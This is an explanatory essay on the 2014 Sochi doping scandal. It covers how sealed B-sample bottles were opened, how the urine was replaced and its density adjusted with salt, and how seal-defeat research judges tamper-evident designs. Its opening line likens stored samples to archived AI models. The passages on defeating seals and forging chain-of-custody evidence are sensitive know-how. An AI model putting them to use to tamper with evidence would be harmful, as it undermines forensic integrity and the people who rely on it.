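# Sample tampering at Sochi 2014 and the integrity of archived test evidence

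## The sealed sample, its custodians and the 2014 Sochi case

At the February 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russia, an on-site laboratory tested athletes' urine for banned drugs. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, later investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the anti-doping rules and accredits the laboratories. He concluded that laboratory staff and Russian security service officers had opened sealed bottles at night and replaced doped Russian athletes' urine with clean urine. A commission of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) reviewed the evidence in 2017 and confirmed that the tampering took place. The Russian authorities admit that individuals broke the rules but deny that the state ever supported doping.

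One party stores a urine sample so that another can test it again years later, and the second test is worthless if somebody has changed the sample in the meantime. Anyone who stores a copy of an AI model for later examination has the same problem, so the Sochi case is relevant outside sport.

### From the athlete to the freezer

At a doping control station near the venue, the athlete urinates while a doping control officer watches. The athlete divides the urine between two glass bottles, the A sample and the B sample, and screws down the caps. Sochi used the BEREG-KIT bottle from the Swiss firm Berlinger, whose cap turns in only one direction and locks as it is tightened. Both bottles carry a code number. The athlete and the officer then complete the doping control form, which links the athlete's name to that number. They also record the urine's specific gravity, its density relative to water.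 The laboratory later measures this again and compares the two figures as a rough check that the urine is still the same.

The bottles travel from the venue to the laboratory with their paperwork. Reception staff log the delivery and separate the pairs. The A bottle goes to the room where analysts draw off small portions for the instruments, and the B bottle goes unopened into cold storage. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) describes a first screen on the A sample, followed by a confirmatory analysis on the same bottle if the screen looks suspicious. If the athlete asks, the laboratory opens the B bottle and repeats the analysis. Staff enter the results in the laboratory's database, the Laboratory Information Management System (LIMS), and report them to WADA's central database.

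Most B bottles therefore stay shut, and they are useful because nobody has touched them. At the time of Sochi, laboratories had to keep samples for at least 90 days. Under the present rules, the authorities may retest stored samples for up to ten years after collection, even if the first result was negative, because better detection methods may find drugs that were missed at the Games. When the IOC retested its samples from Beijing 2008 and London 2012, it found 114 rule violations, 39 of them by Russian athletes, according to Schmid, Mitchell and colleagues (2017), in *IOC Disciplinary Commission's Report to the IOC Executive Board*. The Sochi samples went into storage at the anti-doping laboratory in Lausanne. According to the IOC's *Sochi 2014 re-analysis and investigations*, the IOC re-examined every available Russian urine and blood sample from those Games, and in December 2020 the International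 Testing Agency extended the retesting to all nationalities.

An athlete who dopes can be caught by the test during the Games or by a retest of the stored sample years later. Falsifying a result in a database only gets the athlete past the first test, because the original urine is still in the freezer, whereas replacing the urine in both bottles gets the athlete past both tests.

### What each safeguard is for

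The seal is meant to guarantee that the urine in the bottle is the urine the athlete gave. Honest athletes need assurance that nobody has added a drug, and the authorities need assurance that nobody has removed one. The bottle is tamper-evident, which means that opening it leaves a detectable trace, but no glass bottle is tamper-proof, or impossible to open. The trace only helps if someone looks for it with a fine enough instrument and knows what an untouched cap looks like. McLaren's experts removed caps from such bottles without leaving marks that an untrained eye could see, though marks were visible under a microscope.

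Analysts see only a code number, so they cannot spare a medal winner or frame a rival. But the athlete and everyone who handles the form at the doping control station know the number, and any of them can pass it on.

Chain of custody is the documented sequence of who held the sample, when, and under what conditions. If a bottle is unaccounted for for an hour, the records should show the gap and somebody should have to explain it. But the records depend on the honesty of the custodians who fill them in, and a custodian who takes a bottle out of the room and returns it before morning has no reason to record doing so.

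The remaining safeguard is the laboratory itself. WADA accreditation certifies that a laboratory follows an international standard, and outsiders take it to mean that the custodian is competent and honest. The other safeguards depend on that being true, because the laboratory keeps the bottles and much of the paperwork overnight. At Sochi there was little basis for this trust from the start. Schmid and colleagues report that WADA suspended the Moscow anti-doping laboratory's accreditation on 19 November 2013 and did not restore it until 20 May 2014. In January 2014, during the suspension, WADA authorised the Sochi laboratory, managed by the Moscow laboratory's director, to test at the Games.

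That laboratory was also not independent of the people whose athletes it tested. The Russian Ministry of Sport financed it and subsidised the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA), whose officers helped to collect samples at the Games. The IOC had a guarantee from the Russian government that the anti-doping rules would apply in full and that the laboratory would meet the standard. Russia's head of sport had signed it on the government's behalf in December 2006, before Sochi won the Games.

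### How the tampering came to light

Grigory Rodchenkov, a chemist, directed the Moscow laboratory and, during the Games, the one in Sochi. The Ministry of Sport, under the minister Vitaly Mutko and his deputy Yuri Nagornykh, controlled Russian elite sport and paid for its anti-doping work. According to McLaren's findings, officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB), successor to the Soviet KGB, opened the bottles. McLaren was a long-standing arbitrator at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the tribunal in Lausanne that hears sports disputes.

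No Russian sample tested positive at the Games. The first public sign of trouble came in early December 2014, when the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary about doping in Russian track and field. It relied on testimony and secret recordings from Vitaly Stepanov, a former RUSADA employee, and his wife Yuliya Stepanova, a runner who had been suspended for doping. WADA set up a three-member independent commission, which included McLaren, within two weeks. WADA staff removed more than 3,500 samples from the Moscow laboratory on 17 December.

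That commission reported on 9 November 2015. It found widespread doping in Russian athletics, and that Rodchenkov was central to concealing it and had asked for money to cover up positive tests. He left Russia eight days later. On 12 May 2016 *The New York Times* published his account of what he and others had done in Sochi, and a week later WADA appointed McLaren to investigate whether it was true.

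McLaren had 57 days for his first report, which appeared on 18 July 2016. A second followed on 9 December. The IOC had meanwhile set up two commissions. Samuel Schmid, a former Swiss president, led the one that dealt with the system and the officials. Denis Oswald, an IOC member, led the one that dealt with individual athletes, which had sanctioned 43 of them by the end of 2017. Forty-two appealed. CAS decided 39 of the appeals in February 2018 and the last three in 2020, annulling the sanctions of 30 athletes in all.

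The tampering came to light because a custodian, Rodchenkov, confessed. Twenty-seven months passed between the Games and the article in the *Times*. In that time, WADA set up a commission to investigate Russian doping and removed thousands of bottles from Moscow, and the Sochi samples were in Switzerland, outside Russian control. None of this exposed the swap. Investigators examined the Sochi caps under a microscope after Rodchenkov had publicly described what to look for.

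Rodchenkov's evidence also guided the forensic testing. McLaren began from a dossier that Rodchenkov handed over, and Schmid and colleagues note that the examiners used his lists and spreadsheets to choose their samples. Without his confession, there would probably have been no forensic testing of those caps at all. McLaren (2016) therefore goes too far, as regards the inquiry as a whole, when he claims forcefully in *The Independent Person 2nd Report* that the testing rests on "immutable facts" and does not depend on anyone's word. The claim is fair for a single bottle, since an impossible salt level in the urine is impossible whoever pointed to the bottle.

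Rodchenkov's confession was also incomplete. Neither he nor any other witness McLaren interviewed ever saw anyone take off a cap. An FSB officer took the closed bottles away and brought them back open. Opening the bottles was the one step that nobody could describe, so McLaren commissioned an experiment on unused bottles to show that it was possible.

How far to trust Rodchenkov on the rest is harder to judge. He had been part of the scheme and had a record of taking money, and by 2016 he had good reason to want the protection of the United States. McLaren argued that this last point supported his credibility, because Rodchenkov risked deportation if he proved untruthful and so had a strong motive to be accurate. That argument is reasonable for statements that could be checked, but weaker for those that could not, since a witness in his position might equally want to keep his story valuable.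 McLaren limited his finding of credibility to the subject of his own inquiry.

### What the investigators found about the Russian state

The sharpest disagreement is over how high the scheme reached. In *The Independent Person Report* of July 2016, McLaren wrote that the Moscow laboratory had operated within a "State-dictated failsafe system". He found that the deputy minister learned of every positive screen and decided which athletes to protect, and that the laboratory then reported those athletes' samples as negative. False reports were too risky at Sochi because foreign experts worked in the building, so samples were swapped instead. McLaren found that the ministry "directed, controlled and oversaw" the manipulation, with the active help of the FSB.

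In December McLaren changed his wording, describing an "institutional conspiracy" between athletes and officials "within the Ministry of Sport and its infrastructure", along with the FSB. The new wording refers to institutions but not to the state itself.

Schmid and colleagues had found no "documented, independent and impartial evidence" that "the highest State authority" supported the scheme or knew of it, and they took McLaren's new wording as confirmation. That inference is weaker than it looks, because McLaren wrote in the same December report that the key findings of July "remain unchanged", and he reprinted them with the term "State-dictated". In July he had also made no finding against anyone above the minister, and he had left open whether the top of the FSB or of the state approved what the FSB's officer did in Sochi. The July report attributed the decisions on whom to protect to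 the deputy minister and, in the case of one foreign footballer, to the minister, Mutko, himself. It also cited documents that tended to support Rodchenkov's belief that Mutko knew of the cover-up.

The failure of Schmid's commission to find an order from above is only modest evidence that none existed, because its search could easily have missed one. The commission had no powers of investigation and worked from public material and what people chose to share. McLaren had blacked out many of the names in the emails he published, so the commission could not tell who had received them. The published emails also have a gap from 20 January to 2 March 2014, which covers the Games. A witness told the commission that this was because the Russian staff were using phone calls and text messages then.

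The commission was firmer about Nagornykh, who ranked lower. He appears in so many of the emails, as a recipient or as the authority for a decision, that Schmid and colleagues thought it impossible to conclude he was unaware of the system. They were more careful about Mutko. One email exchange refers a footballer's case to "VL", apparently Mutko's initials. In July 2016 McLaren had taken such evidence to show that the minister made the decision, but Schmid and colleagues judged a single mention too little to prove personal involvement. McLaren sounded more cautious by December 2016, when he told reporters he had no direct evidence of whether Mutko knew. The commission could not establish who had started or led the scheme, but it held that the minister of the time must bear the major part of the administrative responsibility because the failures occurred in bodies under his ministry. Acting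 on the report within days, the IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee and let individual Russians whom it considered clean compete at the 2018 Winter Games under the Olympic flag.

Between 2016 and 2017 Russia began to admit failings but continued to deny that the state had sponsored doping. The Sports Integrity Initiative's *SII Focus 18 July 2016* (2016) quotes a Kremlin statement, issued on the day of McLaren's first report, that dismissed the accusations as resting on "the testimony of one man". By March 2017 President Vladimir Putin was conceding that the country's anti-doping system had failed, while insisting that Russia had never had a state system to support doping. That August the new sports minister and the head of the Russian Olympic Committee wrote to the IOC expressing "sincere regret" for serious violations, which they blamed on individuals. One Russian witness acknowledged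 to Schmid's commission that the doping might have been "of a systemic nature", though not state-sponsored.

Mutko gave the commission the fullest defence. He said that he had dealt with Rodchenkov only over budgets, and that the whole anti-doping world, including WADA, had treated the man as a reliable expert. He pointed out that WADA had congratulated the Sochi laboratory on its efficiency. That praise is awkward for WADA, but it is as consistent with a well-hidden fraud as with no fraud. Mutko also cited the 160 to 200 violations that Russian testing found each year between 2011 and 2015, in 12,000 to 20,000 samples, as proof that the state was fighting doping. Those figures would count against a scheme to protect every athlete, but McLaren had described a selective one, in which the deputy minister let some positives through and stopped others.

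One Russian objection could be tested physically. On 14 November 2017 the Investigative Committee of the Russian Federation, which had a criminal case open against Rodchenkov, told Schmid's commission that its experts rejected the account of the swap and that nobody could open a BEREG-KIT bottle without breaking its integrity. The IOC had by then commissioned forensic scientists at the University of Lausanne to try, and they opened the bottles with a tool built to Rodchenkov's description.

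## How the urine was swapped inside the laboratory

Besides opening bottles without visible damage, the people who replaced the urine at Sochi had to identify which of the coded bottles came from protected Russian athletes and get them out of a locked store. They also had to have suitable clean urine ready and put everything back before the day shift arrived. McLaren's two reports describe how they did this. Much of the description comes from Rodchenkov, who is the only source McLaren cites for several steps.

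### Why the swap took place overnight

Before Sochi, Russian officials relied on drug traces clearing before athletes competed. Ahead of the 2012 London Games, the Moscow laboratory tested doped athletes to see whether the traces would clear in time. Rodchenkov sorted the results by colour, according to *The Independent Person Report*. Red meant the athlete would test positive at the Games and should stay at home, yellow meant traces remained but should clear in time, and green meant the athlete could go.

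With this method, athletes had to stop or cut back their drugs before competing, and a later retest might still find traces. Rodchenkov said that he later warned Mutko that the Russian team would be in trouble if anyone reanalysed the London samples. Replacing the urine solved both problems, so an athlete could keep taking drugs up to the Games or even through them.

Russian officials had tried the swap twice in 2013. Rodchenkov told McLaren that the laboratory replaced a limited number of B samples at the World University Games in Kazan that July, which McLaren regards as a dry run. The Moscow laboratory later destroyed the Kazan samples, so McLaren could not check this account. Rodchenkov also recalled replacing the urine of four or five athletes after the World Athletics Championships in Moscow that August. The laboratory had plenty of time to do this because it reported the positive samples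 as negative during the event and swapped the urine afterwards, before shipping the bottles to Lausanne.

Foreign specialists worked in the Sochi laboratory, so the clean urine had to be in the bottle before the first analysis. The whole swap had to fit between an evening delivery and the next morning's shift, and most of the preparation described below was done to meet that deadline.

### The protected athletes and their clean urine

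Rodchenkov gave McLaren a spreadsheet of 37 athletes in various winter sports, whom he described as medal hopefuls under state protection. It was titled "Duchess", the nickname of a three-steroid mixture he had developed. According to *The Independent Person Report*, the investigators recovered the original file and examined its metadata, which records who made a file and when. The author was Alexey Velikodny of the Centre of Sports Preparation, a Ministry of Sport body that trained the national teams. The file dated from February 2014.

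This is good evidence that an official outside the laboratory listed those athletes, under the name of a steroid cocktail, in the month of the Games. The file alone does not show that anyone planned to replace their urine. McLaren relied for that on Rodchenkov, who said the laboratory was to swap every sample from an athlete on the list. The date also suggests an earlier list, since somebody had to decide whose urine to collect before the Games began.

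Irina Rodionova, the Centre's deputy director, organised the collection. At the Games she was accredited as a member of the Russian Olympic Committee's staff, and Schmid and colleagues give her title there as Head of Monitoring and Management of Anti-Doping Programmes. Each athlete had to supply up to four or five samples, taken at various hours of the day when the drugs should have cleared. Urine density varies with how much a person has drunk, so a range of samples would have given the laboratory a better chance of finding one close to the density recorded on the doping control form.

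Rodionova or Velikodny carried the samples to the Moscow laboratory, where analysts checked that they were clean. Rodchenkov said that the analysts did not know what the urine was for. They had little reason to ask, because other samples also arrived in odd containers. After London, officials had stopped using official bottles for the tests before competitions, and athletes were handing in their urine in Coke bottles and baby bottles.

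The clean samples went back to the Centre, where staff catalogued them under each athlete's name. The FSB then took them to Sochi and kept them frozen in its command centre, next door to the laboratory. Rodchenkov was not confident that the samples were in good order, and he asked to see them as the Games approached. Nagornykh arranged for the FSB to let him in. Rodchenkov told McLaren that he found three or four full-size freezers filled with shopping bags, each with an athlete's surname on it. McLaren cites no other witness to the freezers.

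### How the code numbers stopped being anonymous

According to Rodchenkov, each protected athlete photographed the doping control form after giving a sample and sent the picture to Rodionova, who passed the details on to him. The athletes never contacted the laboratory. The photograph showed the code number, which identified the bottle, and the specific gravity, which the replacement urine had to match.

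McLaren's accounts of this step differ slightly. In December 2016 he wrote that athletes photographed the form. The July text, *The Independent Person Report*, says they photographed the number on the bottle. It also gives Rodchenkov's evidence that an FSB agent in every doping control station sent the forms to Rodionova. All of this may be true, since a careful organiser would want a second way of getting the information in case an athlete forgot.

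Whether the athletes or the FSB agents sent the photographs of the forms matters a great deal for judging what the athletes knew. In its decision against the bobsledder Ilvir Khuzin, the IOC (2017) concluded that the athletes must have been fully implicated. If they sent the photographs themselves, that conclusion is hard to avoid, because there is no obvious innocent reason to send a sample's code number to a sports official. If the FSB agents sent them, an athlete only needed to provide clean urine. An athlete used to unofficial tests before competitions might have thought the request for urine was for another such test. That athlete would still have had reason to suspect doping, but might not have known about the swap.

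Rodionova also told Rodchenkov during the day which athletes were due to give samples. McLaren could not find out how she knew. The advance notice was important because the replacement urine was frozen and had to thaw without heating, which can degrade urine. As the names came in, an FSB officer, Evgeny Blokhin, went to the command centre, picked out the right athlete's urine and left it to thaw in what McLaren calls the operations room, beside the secure part of the laboratory.

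Meanwhile, the day's bottles went from the venues to the Olympic Village, where Evgeny Antilsky of RUSADA prepared the shipments. *Affidavit of Dr. Grigory M. Rodchenkov* (Rodchenkov, 2017), sworn for Schmid's commission, identified Antilsky as the manager of the village's doping control station, through which all the samples passed. Rodchenkov had told McLaren that Antilsky always put the Russian samples in the late delivery and let the laboratory's head of reception know when they were coming. Those bottles therefore arrived towards the end of the working day, a few hours before the building emptied.

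### From the storeroom to the hole in the wall

Evgeny Kudryavtsev, the head of reception, met the delivery. He completed the usual paperwork, including the chain-of-custody confirmation, and put the A and B bottles on separate trolleys. McLaren found that he was the only laboratory employee with access to the long-term store. Kudryavtsev wheeled the B bottles into the store, slipped those of the protected athletes into his coat pocket and left the others on the shelves. His job took him in and out of the store, so nobody had reason to watch him. He then took the A bottles to the aliquoting room, where analysts draw off the portions they test.

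The aliquoting room was inside the laboratory's secure area, and the operations room was just outside it. Rodchenkov's second in command, Yury Chizhov, suggested making a hole in the wall between them. Nagornykh approved the idea, and Chizhov and Blokhin travelled to Sochi to arrange the drilling. The hole allowed bottles to leave the secure area without anyone carrying them through a door. A fire exit was close to both rooms, but Rodchenkov said that it was always locked and that trying to use it would have set off an alarm and a camera.

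Around midnight, after the last foreign staff had left, Kudryavtsev passed the A and B bottles through the wall to Rodchenkov, Chizhov and Blokhin. The A bottles were easier because the laboratory opens them for its own tests and closes them afterwards with a stopper. The B bottles had to look untouched. Blokhin took them away and returned them within two hours with the caps off. Rodchenkov swore that Blokhin had a team of FSB officers for this work.

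Blokhin's role has better independent support than most of the story. Witnesses told McLaren they had seen him enter the laboratory when others were leaving for the evening, sometimes in the uniform of Bilfinger, the company that maintained the building. *The Independent Person Report* reproduces the list of people cleared to enter, which includes him as a Bilfinger employee. Early architectural drawings show rooms for the FSB inside the laboratory building, and witnesses confirmed that Blokhin used a fourth-floor office near Rodchenkov's.

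Blokhin's disguise as a plumber supports Rodchenkov's account more than the FSB's presence at the laboratory does. Any Olympic host might post security officers at a sensitive building, but an officer there only to guard it would not normally need a disguise to get in. None of this proves that Blokhin carried bottles.

### Matching the density

Rodchenkov and his colleagues now had an empty B bottle and some thawed urine from the same athlete. They added table salt if the urine's specific gravity was lower than the figure on the doping control form, and distilled water if it was higher.

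Raising urine from a specific gravity of 1.010 to 1.020 takes roughly 1.4 grams of salt per 100 millilitres, because a one per cent salt solution is about 0.7 per cent denser than water. That is only about a quarter of a teaspoon, but it can easily be more than all the salt originally in the urine.

McLaren's two accounts also differ on who adjusted the urine and when. In July he described Rodchenkov and his team adjusting it after the caps came off. In December he wrote that Chizhov did it beforehand, while the laboratory was still waiting for the foreign staff to go home. Adjusting it earlier would have saved time on a busy night. The outcome was the same either way, and the discrepancy is the kind to expect when a witness describes a routine he repeated on many nights.

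They filled both bottles with the clean urine, screwed the B caps back on, put the stoppers in the A bottles and passed everything back to Kudryavtsev. In the morning the day shift analysed the A samples as usual and found no banned substances.

### The safeguards and the people who got past them

The table sets each step against the safeguard it defeated. The last column lists what McLaren offers in support besides Rodchenkov's own testimony.

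| Step | Safeguard defeated | Insiders needed | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing clean urine in advance | Tests of whose urine is in the bottle | The athlete, Rodionova, Velikodny, the FSB | The "Duchess" spreadsheet, which names athletes but does not show that the urine existed |
| Learning the day's names early | Short notice of testing | Rodionova, by unknown means | None |
| Sending a picture of the form | The anonymous code | The athlete, or an FSB agent at the station | None |
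| Holding Russian bottles for the late delivery | The presence of foreign staff by day | Antilsky | None |
| Taking B bottles from the store | The locked store and the chain of custody | Kudryavtsev | None |
| Passing bottles through the wall | The laboratory's secure area | Kudryavtsev, Chizhov, Blokhin | Floor plans, which show the rooms |
| Removing the caps | The seal | Blokhin and his team | Sightings of Blokhin, the access list, marks inside the caps |
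| Adjusting the density | The comparison with the form | Rodchenkov, Chizhov | Salt levels that no healthy person could produce, in some samples |

In the Khuzin decision, the IOC held that McLaren's findings did not depend on Rodchenkov alone, and pointed to other witnesses, e-mails, the bottles, the salt and the DNA. That is right about the swap as a whole, but this evidence supports the preparations and the condition of the bottles afterwards much better than it supports the account of how the bottles were moved. Rodchenkov is the source for Kudryavtsev's coat pocket and the hole in the wall, the two details that explain how a bottle left a locked store inside a secure area.

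McLaren may have had more support than he published. He also interviewed witnesses whom he promised not to name, and described their evidence as highly credible corroboration, but readers cannot tell which steps they confirmed. Rodchenkov kept a handwritten diary throughout 2014 and cites it in his affidavit. Notes made on the day are stronger evidence than memories two years later, though they still come from the same witness. McLaren's investigators looked for Rodchenkov's fingerprints and DNA on the B bottles and could not confirm either. This is only weak evidence against him, since a chemist wearing gloves might leave neither.

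If Rodchenkov's account of the middle steps is accurate, the operation depended heavily on a few people. Kudryavtsev could have stopped it by refusing to remove the bottles from the store. As the only employee with access, he was also the only one who would normally have noticed they were missing.

The safeguards were less separate than they look in the table. Kudryavtsev and Chizhov worked for Rodchenkov at the anti-doping centre, Antilsky for RUSADA, and Rodionova and Velikodny for the Centre of Sports Preparation. The Ministry of Sport financed all three organisations. Schmid and colleagues add that the organising committee of the Games had signed an agreement with Rodchenkov, as head of the anti-doping centre, to carry out the doping controls. Apart from the FSB, which did not answer to the ministry, nearly everyone the conspirators needed already worked within the same system, so they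 did not have to corrupt a series of independent bodies.

### Why the replacement urine passed the checks

The organisers stored several samples of clean urine from every protected athlete because an investigator who suspected a swap could compare the DNA in the bottle with the athlete's. Urine from a few healthy volunteers would have been easier to collect and would also have passed a drug test, but it would have failed the DNA comparison.

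McLaren pointed out that consistent DNA across an athlete's samples was what he would expect if the laboratory had used that athlete's stored urine. Untouched samples would also have consistent DNA, so a match is not evidence for or against a suspected athlete.

Using the athlete's own urine also helps with a second check, the steroid profile. This is a set of measurements of the steroids that the body makes naturally, including the ratio of testosterone to a related compound, epitestosterone. The profile differs from person to person but stays fairly steady in one person over time, so a sudden change can reveal doping or somebody else's urine. Until the end of 2013, WADA could ask a laboratory for a profile but did not require one for every sample, and McLaren judged that people swapping urine had little reason to worry about a mismatch. From 1 January 2014, five weeks before the Games opened,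 every accredited laboratory had to enter each sample's profile in WADA's central database. It is not clear whether the Sochi organisers were thinking of this rule when they began collecting urine, but it made another person's urine riskier to use, because a mismatch could appear in routine data without anyone ordering a DNA test.

The density check failed because the people replacing the urine knew from a picture of the doping control form what density they had to match, and they had an easy way to match it.

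Adding salt to the stored urine let the laboratory match the specific gravity on the form, but it distorted the urine's composition. Specific gravity reflects everything dissolved in a sample, including salts, urea and other waste, so very different mixtures can have the same value. The distortion later exposed some of the swaps, but only where the laboratory had needed to make a large adjustment. Stored urine that was already close to the figure on the form needed little or no salt and would have looked normal.

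### The late additions

The list of protected athletes kept growing after urine collection ended. Rodionova could extend protection to anyone she chose, and Rodchenkov recalled that she added several athletes during the Games. McLaren found that none of the women's ice hockey players were on the original list. They were added during the Games or just before.

The months of preparation had not taken place for these athletes, who were late additions. McLaren wrote in *The Independent Person Report* that they did supply clean urine, but that Rodchenkov had no chance to test it beforehand. By December, Rodchenkov was saying that he had worried at the time about having no clean urine for them at all. He doubted whether the hockey player he was discussing had ever given any, and thought that the FSB might have used other athletes' urine instead.

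Both solutions were risky. Untested urine from the player herself might still contain drugs and produce the positive result that the swap was meant to prevent. Somebody else's urine, even if clean, could have the wrong DNA and steroid profile. It was also hard to predict how many replacements would be needed, because an athlete could give more than one sample. One of the hockey players gave two during the Games, and each needed its own replacement.

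Another person's urine could pass the next morning's analysis, which tested for drugs and not DNA. But the bottles would stay frozen in Lausanne for years, and an investigator could expose the swap by running other tests. DNA tests that McLaren commissioned in 2016 found male DNA in samples from two of the women players.

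## How the bottle's seal worked and failed

The swap at Sochi depended on removing the caps from the B bottles and putting the same caps back on. Berlinger had designed the bottle so that nobody could do this unnoticed, and the Moscow laboratory still could not do it at all in 2012.

### A cap that turns only one way

The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2017/A/5422 Aleksandr Zubkov v. International Olympic Committee (IOC)*, the award in a Russian bobsledder's appeal, explains how the parts fit together. The glass bottle has a screw thread with a ring of four glass teeth below it. The plastic cap contains a plastic seal, a steel spring and a toothed metal ring. A loose red ring stops the cap from closing by accident, and the athlete removes it before screwing the cap down. The spring then pushes the metal ring onto the glass teeth, so the cap can tighten but not unscrew.

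The cap clicks as it turns, 12 times in a full turn and up to 15 times in all. Berlinger's instructions consider the bottle sealed, meaning that urine will not leak out, after five to seven clicks. Two bottles can therefore both be watertight and resist unscrewing even if one cap is much tighter than the other. The tightness of the cap mattered a great deal to anyone trying to force it off.

A laboratory has to break the cap of a B bottle to reach the urine. *Mystery in Sochi Doping Case Lies With Tamper-Proof Bottle*, a May 2016 *New York Times* article reposted by Sports.ru, describes a machine that Berlinger sold for about $2,000 to crack the cap in half. Every cap carries a seven-digit code, so someone who breaks one cannot replace it with a cap from a new kit. An attacker has to forge a cap with the right number or remove the original intact. McLaren's investigators found that the Sochi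 caps were genuine, which meant that the FSB had reused them.

### Who the design was meant to stop

Before the scandal, Berlinger told customers on its website that unauthorised opening would either destroy a bottle or leave "visible traces of tampering". The day after the *Times* published Rodchenkov's account, Berlinger (2016) replied that its kits were secure if customers followed the instructions, and that a neutral laboratory had tested and certified them. After McLaren's first report in July, the company went further and wrote that neither it nor a certified Swiss institute had ever managed to open a sealed bottle in tests, including the Sochi model. The Citizens Commission, an online compilation of criticisms of McLaren's work, quotes this reply.

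Tests of this kind show that the testers failed with the methods they tried. They are good evidence that the seal is secure against an attacker who has a few minutes alone with a bottle, no special tools, no spare bottles and no chance to practise. A coach or a courier might face those limits, but the FSB and a laboratory that handled such bottles every working day did not.

In September 2012, WADA unexpectedly told the Moscow laboratory to send both bottles of 67 stored samples to Lausanne. According to McLaren, Rodchenkov knew that ten of the samples contained drugs. He had clean urine from eight of the athletes and put it into their A bottles overnight, but he could not yet open the B bottles without destroying the caps. Eight samples therefore went to Switzerland with clean urine in the A bottle and doped urine in the B bottle.

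The seal had worked as Berlinger promised, and anyone who opened those B bottles could have exposed the fraud. In December 2012 Darya Pishchalnikova, a discus thrower who had tested positive in the retests, wrote to WADA that the laboratory had swapped A samples. She asked WADA to test all the B bottles, but it did not.

Russian officials learned from the episode that they needed a way to open the B bottle. McLaren found that the FSB had been working on one since 2011 and that WADA's request made the work urgent. Rodchenkov said that the FSB officer Blokhin collected bottles and caps from the Moscow laboratory for this work. In February 2013 the laboratory received the first sign of success, and FSB officers tested the method there on the samples of two cyclists. The swaps at the Kazan and Moscow competitions that summer gave them more practice before the Olympics. By December 2014, according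 to Rodchenkov, they could open a whole batch of bottles in the Moscow laboratory in one night.

Berlinger later presented the FSB as an opponent that no manufacturer could have planned for. The company's spokesman, Hans Klaus, told reporters that "you cannot avoid a system like the Russians built up" (*Daily Herald*, 2016). This is a reasonable defence of the company's honesty but a weaker one of the bottle's security, because two groups of outsiders soon opened the bottle without a security service's help.

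### How outsiders opened the bottle

McLaren hired a toolmarks examiner from a testing organisation based in Britain to experiment on unused bottles. The examiner took off a cap and screwed it back on, leaving scratches visible only under a microscope. The examiner did this within the 57 days of McLaren's first inquiry, whereas the FSB had worked on the problem from 2011 to 2013, but the examiner had the great advantage of Rodchenkov's assurance that someone had already succeeded.

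The Lausanne forensic team, led by Christophe Champod, took longer because it wanted to leave as few marks as possible. Over six months it tried about 20 tools on about 20 bottles before it could reliably open a bottle and reseal it with the same cap. It then reopened 21 more bottles to study the damage. The team had closed each of these to between 6 and 11 clicks, rather than the full 15, because a looser cap comes off with less force and fewer scratches. The tools still left marks inside the caps, though fewer as the team became more skilled.

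Opening tighter bottles, closed to 14 or 15 clicks, took more force, which left many more marks and eventually broke the team's tool. Champod told the Court of Arbitration for Sport that the team had opened three or four fully closed bottles at an early stage, using other tools. The Swedish National Forensic Centre, which audited the work for the IOC, reported that the final method could not open bottles closed to 14 or 15 clicks without seriously damaging the cap or the tools.

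The Russian Investigative Committee's experts had said that nobody could open the bottle without breaking its integrity. They were therefore wrong about loosely closed bottles, though much closer to right about tightly closed ones. Neither experiment establishes how the FSB opened the bottles, and Champod conceded that he had "no idea" what tools anyone had used on the Sochi samples. Rodchenkov later recalled seeing the FSB's instruments on a workbench, and McLaren thought they were similar to the British expert's.

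The results also expose a weakness in the design, because the athlete tightens the cap. An honest athlete who fears being framed by an official has every reason to close the bottle properly, but one who expects someone to open it later has a reason not to tighten it fully. Champod (2017), in *Summary of the methodology development and the results obtained*, estimated that 15 suspect bottles had originally been closed to 12 clicks or fewer, and the arbitrators later had to decide how to interpret such bottles.

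### How other seals compare

Berlinger's bottle was much harder to defeat than most seals. Defeating a seal means getting past it and then restoring or replacing it so that nobody notices. From the early 1990s Roger Johnston led a team that assessed seals for government agencies and private companies, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne, both US Department of Energy laboratories. Johnston and Garcia covered 94 seals in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, and the team's total later reached 244, ranging from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* reports that over half of the 244 were in use for critical purposes and about 19 per cent had a role in nuclear safeguards, the checks that nuclear material has not gone missing.

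The team found a way to defeat every one of the seals. The median attack took 43 seconds and used $5 worth of tools and supplies, and the median time to devise one was 12 minutes. The means were higher, at 1.4 minutes, $78 and 2.3 hours, because a minority of seals were far more difficult than the rest. All these times assume an attacker who has practised the attack and works alone with simple methods. They are little guide to what an opportunist could do with an unfamiliar seal.

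The Lausanne team took six months, far longer than the median of 12 minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the bottle's security, because Champod's team was trying to limit marks that only a microscope would reveal, while a seal inspector with a torch applies a lower standard. But the FSB's long effort also suggests that the bottle was hard to defeat. In seal research, the BEREG-KIT would rank among the harder products to defeat, though these still fail against someone who has time to prepare.

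The prices of the 244 seals differed by a factor of up to 10,000, but price barely predicted how long a seal would hold out. Across 393 attacks, the correlation between cost and attack time was 0.10, so price accounted for about one per cent of the variation. Each extra dollar went with roughly a quarter of a second more attack time. A Los Alamos National Laboratory press release on an earlier round of tests reported a similar result, although the expensive seals had been expected to be the hardest to defeat.

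The same release suggests why the money made so little difference. In most of the attacks, the team opened the seal, closed it again and repaired the damage. A stronger or more complicated seal may take more effort to open, but that doesn't help if the inspector misses the repair. Unlike a lock, a seal only records that someone got in, and the record has no effect until an inspector reads it. Detecting an attack therefore depends more on the inspection than on the price of the seal.

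Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, stated as a maxim that any seal can be defeated, and wrote that makers and users typically overestimate, often greatly, how hard theirs is to defeat. Berlinger's July 2016 statement that no one had ever opened one of its sealed bottles in a test fits his description of makers well.

### Berlinger's defence of the bottle

By December 2016 McLaren had published photographs and expert reports, and Berlinger no longer relied on the claim that nobody could open the bottle. In a statement of 12 December, it argued that its bottles were "tamper-evident", meaning that a specialist could always detect interference, and that this feature had "played no small part" in McLaren's findings. On this view, the scratches inside the caps showed that the product worked.

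If the replacement urine was the athlete's own and had needed little added salt, the marks inside the cap could be the only physical sign that anyone had opened the bottle. Investigators would not have had this evidence if the bottle had used a plain screw top.

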